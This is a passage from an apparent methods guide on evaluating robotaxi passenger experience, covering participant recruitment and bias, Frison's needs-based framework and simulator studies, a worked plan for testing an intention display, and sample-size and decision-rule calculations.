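Passengers' needs differ greatly between disabilities. Spoken information, for example, doesn't help a deaf passenger. Yet *Driving Towards Inclusion* (Bastola, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that almost all earlier reviews of in-car interaction had overlooked personalisation. It is therefore better to recruit people according to the part of the ride that the design affects than to set a target such as "ten disabled participants". Wheelchair users and people with weak hands should test a new door, and people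 with hearing loss or unclear speech should test a new voice system.

### Older people, children and people who ride together

When someone can't take the ride, like the older Delft participant with the walking frame, a planner should record why, because the same problem with the vehicle may also prevent them from using the service.

Children need different questions. An eight-year-old may not know what "dependable" means but can show an evaluator what they would do if the car stopped. A parent's opinion is worth collecting separately, since it may determine whether the child rides alone. The evaluator needs the parent's consent and the child's agreement.

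Most studies test people alone, although many passengers travel with someone else. Large, Harvey and Burnett (2024), in *How Will Drivers and Passengers Interact in Future Automated Vehicles?*, invited 18 pairs to make three journeys in a Level 3 simulator. The pairs played cards and chess, solved crosswords and commented on the traffic. Some drivers missed their exit on the first journey, apparently because they were absorbed in a game. In a robotaxi, where passengers don't have to watch for exits, the same absorption would probably be a sign of a good ride.

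A companion can also explain a sudden stop or calm a nervous passenger, so a design that works for pairs may fail for someone alone. Pairs affect the sample size as well, because two people in one car experience the same braking and influence each other's opinions. If their ratings have a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of participants for estimating an average is:

34 ÷ (1 + 0.5) ≈ 23

Seventeen pairs therefore provide about as much information as 23 people who rode separately.

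### Detecting a sample of enthusiasts

An advertisement for a free ride in a driverless car will mostly attract people who like the idea. A short questionnaire can reveal this bias if participants answer it before they see the vehicle. *When2Talk* (2026), a study of when an in-car assistant should speak, asked participants about their previous experience with automated vehicles and their trust in them. If the questions copy the wording of a national survey, the planner can also compare the two sets of answers to see how unusual the sample is.

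In Batur and Pendyala's survey, about 25% of US adults were comfortable riding in a driverless car. Suppose 28 of 40 participants (70%) say before a study that they are comfortable doing so. After the ride, these 28 rate their comfort at 6 out of 7 on average, and the other 12 rate it at 4.

Average in the sample: 0.70 × 6 + 0.30 × 4 = 5.4

Average with the public's mix of attitudes: 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 4 = 4.5

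The enthusiasts have raised the result by almost a point. Weighting nominally corrects for this, but three quarters of the result then depends on 12 people, who may not represent those unwilling to take part. It is better to set quotas during recruitment, for example by closing registration to comfortable people once ten have signed up. Enthusiasm, like politeness, biases the results less when the same people compare two designs.

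### Frison's framework for combining measures

Triangulation means using different kinds of measure to answer one question. It helps only if the measures have different weaknesses. If a polite passenger fills in three questionnaires after a free ride, for example, all three will probably be too favourable.

*The DAUX Framework* (Frison, 2020), a doctoral thesis on user experience in driving automation, offers a way to choose which measures to combine. It is based on the idea that people have good experiences when a product satisfies the psychological needs that matter in that situation. The framework lists seven needs: autonomy, competence, meaning, stimulation, security, relatedness and popularity.

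An evaluator first describes the users, the setting and the limits that the automation level places on them. Interviews or earlier research then show which needs matter there. The evaluator forms a hypothesis about how a design could satisfy those needs, builds the design, and tests it from three perspectives:

| Perspective | Question | Example for a robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | What do people do? | Whether they return to their book after a stop |
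| Product | What do they think of the product? | Ratings of the screen's clarity |
| Experience | How do they feel, and which needs does the ride satisfy? | Ratings of security and autonomy |

The robotaxi examples are new, because many of the behavioural measures Frison suggests, such as take-over performance and lane position, need a driver. The list of needs also omits physical ones. When 30 people from the car industry tried the framework in a workshop, the group that had chosen motion sickness struggled to use it. An evaluator should add sickness and physical comfort whatever the interviews suggest.

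### Optional control on a simulated motorway

Frison applied the framework to Levels 4 and 5 in two studies. In the first, 30 students and university staff took three fully automated drives of three minutes each in a moving simulator, covering a highway, a country road and a city with different amounts of traffic. After each drive, an interviewer asked whether they would want automation there, then used a technique called laddering, which means asking why repeatedly until the participant reached an underlying need.

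Participants wanted automation in 66 of the 90 interviews (73%), but they made slightly more negative statements about needs (89) than positive ones (83). Statements about security were mostly positive for the highway (15 positive, 2 negative) but mostly negative for the city (10 positive, 14 negative). Of the 31 statements about stimulation, 28 were negative, and 18 of those concerned the highway.

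A significance test confirmed that security varied by road type, but the test assumed the statements were independent, although the same people made several of them. The counts also don't rank the needs reliably. Competence came up only twice, yet it differed clearly between conditions in the next study.

The hypothesis was that some optional control would make automated highway driving less dull, so the car drove itself but let the person speed up or brake with the pedals and start a lane change with the indicator. Twenty-seven students, aged 19 to 35, tried this design, manual driving and full automation for ten minutes each, in random order.

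| Median rating | Manual | Fully automated | Optional control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs satisfied overall (maximum 7) | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Autonomy (maximum 7) | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Competence (maximum 7) | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Positive feelings | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Calm | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Fatigue | 2 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Product's practical quality | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Product's stimulating quality | 4 | 5 | 5 |

People felt far more autonomous and less tired with the pedals, but their product ratings did not differ between full automation and optional control. An evaluator who used only the product questionnaire would have concluded that the pedals made no difference. This is a realistic mistake. Díaz-Oreiro, López and colleagues (2021), in *UX Evaluation with Standardized Questionnaires in Ubiquitous Computing and Ambient Intelligence*, reviewed 548 studies that used one of three standard UX questionnaires, including the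 one in this experiment, and found that almost four in ten used nothing else.

The other measures mostly supported the hypothesis. In interviews, 48% of participants named optional control as the most enjoyable condition, 15% full automation and 11% manual driving. With optional control, participants changed lanes an average of 17.6 times, or about once every 34 seconds. They clearly used the feature, but in a ten-minute drive this may partly reflect its novelty.

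The results don't show that robotaxi passengers need an accelerator. The participants were young, most travelled by car regularly, and they apparently had nothing else to do during the automated drive. Full automation might have scored much better with a film to watch or a friend along. Several of Ma's participants wanted the car to consult them about detours, which is a more practical form of control. Some also wanted to sit in the driver's seat, so it would be wrong to assume that only motorists care about the pleasure of driving.

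### A worked plan for a screen that shows the car's intentions

Suppose a robotaxi company's cars have a screen that shows a map and an arrival time. Its designers want to add the car's planned path and, whenever the car stops, a short reason such as "Waiting for people to cross". Would these additions improve the ride?

"Improve" is too vague to test, so the planner follows Frison and interviews a dozen passengers about unexplained stops. The planner finds that the main issue is security, and now asks whether passengers feel safer on a ride with the new screen than on the same ride with the old one.

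Earlier work gives some reason to expect this. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) reviews findings that showing the car's planned path increased trust, while showing other road users' predicted paths increased cognitive load. The new screen therefore leaves out other road users' paths. Both screens also need to look equally polished, because Frison concluded from a Level 2 study that an interface's looks and ease of use can affect how secure people feel, regardless of how well the car drives.

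The planner chooses one measure to decide the question and several to help explain the answer:

| Measure | Kind | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety: the average of three answers from 1 to 5, with anxiety reversed | Experience | Decides the question |
| Highest sickness rating | Experience | Shows whether looking at the screen makes people ill |
| "The screen unnecessarily interrupted what I was doing", from 1 to 7 | Product | Shows whether the messages are a nuisance |
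| Minutes spent on what the passenger had wanted to do | Behavioural | Shows whether reassurance lets people stop watching |
| "Why did the car stop?", checked against the script | Understanding | Shows whether passengers read the situation correctly |

The interruption statement adapts one from *When2Talk*, which asked about the vehicle's spoken messages.

Ten people first try the messages in a fixed simulator, which is good enough for checking the wording. The main study needs real traffic and an empty front seat. Each participant rides alone in a driverless car on the same 15-minute route, twice, a week apart. A random half get the new screen first. On each ride the car halts for 30 seconds in a quiet street, behind a van blocking the lane on one ride and for a group of people crossing on the other. Staff stage both halts. The planner balances the two halts across the screens, so that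 the one that is easier to explain doesn't always occur with the same screen. Passengers answer the questions immediately after the ride, so that answering doesn't disturb the ride itself.

The planner recruits 40 adults, at most ten of whom are already comfortable with driverless cars. At least ten are 65 or older, and at least ten don't drive. If 15% drop out or have unusable data, 34 remain.

Blind passengers get a separate study with a spoken version of the messages, because the silent screen in the main study can't help them. If four blind passengers joined the main sample and the screen raised the other 30 participants' ratings by 0.4 points, the average gain would fall to 0.35 (30 × 0.4 ÷ 34), and the report would still contain nothing useful about blind passengers.

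### Where the number 34 comes from

*Sample Size Justification* recommends starting with the smallest effect that would be of interest. Here the company decides that a gain of less than 0.4 points on the five-point scale would not justify the work. Earlier rides suggest that individual changes between two rides have a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The standardised effect, d, is:

d = 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5

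By convention, this is a medium effect. For an 80% chance of detecting it with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the approximate numbers are:

each person tries both screens: n = 7.84 ÷ d² = 31.4

each person tries one screen: n per group = 2 × 7.84 ÷ d² = 62.7

The exact calculation adds a few people to account for uncertainty in the standard deviation. The study then needs 34 people if everyone tries both screens, or 128 (64 in each group) if each person tries only one.

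There is a trap in this comparison, as Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, explains. When each person tries both versions, researchers can divide the average change either by the spread of the changes or by the ordinary spread of the ratings. Only the first version of d belongs in the formula above. If a paper reports the other, the planner can convert it using r, the correlation between a person's two ratings:

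d for the formula = reported d ÷ √(2 × (1 − r))

With a reported d of 0.5, the study needs 34 people if r is 0.5, about 53 if r is 0.2, and 21 if r is 0.7. People who felt safe on one ride usually feel safe on the next, so r is often fairly high, but different traffic on the two days will lower it.

Assuming a medium effect may also be optimistic. Brysbaert recommends planning for a d of 0.4 when there is no better information, because large replication projects found an average effect of about that size. That requires 52 people if everyone tries both versions, or 100 per group if each person tries only one. The plan here would also need 52 people if the changes had a standard deviation of 1 point. A pilot with ten people can reveal a confusing message but is far too small to estimate d.

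Díaz-Oreiro and colleagues found a median of 20 participants in the UX questionnaire studies, and 30 in those published in journals. If 20 people try both versions of a design, the chance of detecting a medium effect is about 56%, compared with about 18% if they are split into two groups of ten. Not all of those studies compared two designs, so 20 participants may have been enough for some. But small comparisons also exaggerate effects. With 20 people trying both versions, only a measured d above 0.47 is statistically significant, so if researchers publish only significant results, smaller measured effects never appear in print.

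### Analysis and decision rule

For each passenger, the planner subtracts the safety rating with the old screen from the rating with the new one. Suppose the 34 changes average 0.45 points, with a standard deviation of 0.8. The 95% confidence interval is:

0.45 ± 2.03 × 0.8 ÷ √34 = 0.45 ± 0.28

The plausible range is therefore from 0.17 to 0.73 points. The company wrote down what it would do before anyone took a ride:

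| Confidence interval | Decision |
|---|---|
| Above zero, reaching 0.4 or more | Introduce the screen, if the other measures show no serious harm |
| Upper end below 0.4 | Keep the old screen |
| Includes both zero and 0.4 | Undecided, so run a new and larger study |

The result meets the condition in the top row. An average gain of 0.1 would have given a range from −0.18 to 0.38, and the company would have kept the old screen. A gain of 0.2 would have left the choice undecided. Adding passengers a few at a time until the result becomes significant is not an acceptable way to settle it, because each extra test raises the chance of a false positive.

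The company also needs to define "serious harm" in advance. It could hold the new screen back if the average interruption rating rises by a point, or if three more passengers reach nausea with it than with the old one. These limits are crude with 34 people, so the company should keep watching complaints after launch.

A passenger who gets the new screen first learns why the car tends to stop, and may stay calm with the old screen a week later. That would make the new screen look less useful than it is. Random order doesn't remove this problem, so the planner should check whether the gain was smaller among people who started with the new screen. If it was much smaller, comparing only the two groups' first rides would be fairer, but 17 people per group is too few for a conclusive result.

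### When the measures disagree

If passengers feel safer with the new screen but fewer of them can correctly say why the car stopped, the company should fix the messages before introducing the screen, because it is reassuring passengers without helping them understand the car. If they feel safer but spend the ride staring at the screen instead of reading, the designers could try showing the path only when something unusual happens.

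Passengers could also rate the new screen highly but feel no safer. The answer to the company's question would then be no, though the screen may still be worth having as decoration.

None of these cases should be decided by counting favourable results. The company was asking about safety, so perceived safety was the deciding measure, and four favourable results on other measures can't override it. Averaging the measures into a single score would be worse, because an attractive screen could then offset a frightening ride. Evaluators should also choose the deciding measure before they see the results, because with ten independent measures, even a useless screen has a 40% chance of showing a significant difference on at least one.

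When results conflict, the planner should first look for a measurement error, such as a question that passengers misread or a camera that lost track of their eyes. The planner should then check whether the conflicting results came from the same passengers. If 20 people felt safer and a different 14 found the messages annoying, a setting that turns the messages off may be the answer. If the same people felt both, a few interviews will probably explain more than further statistics.

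A non-significant result doesn't show that there is no difference, so two measures don't contradict each other merely because one is significant and the other isn't. According to Brysbaert, showing that an effect lies within 0.2 standard deviations of zero takes about 215 people who try both versions.

### Judging someone else's study

| Question to ask | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Could these people be the service's passengers? | All are employees, students or licensed drivers, and nobody asked their opinion beforehand |
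| What did they ride in, and who was with them? | The report generalises to empty robotaxis from rides with a safety operator |
| Does each measure describe the passenger? | Lane position or braking appears as evidence about a display |
| What was the new design compared with? | A blank screen, or an older design that looks unfinished |
| Which result was supposed to decide the question? | Many measures, with only the favourable ones in the summary |
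| How large a difference could the study detect? | Ten people per group and a conclusion of "no effect" |
| Whose data are missing? | The researchers dropped people who felt sick, made errors or wore glasses, without giving numbers |
| How long did people use it? | One short ride supports a claim about daily travel |
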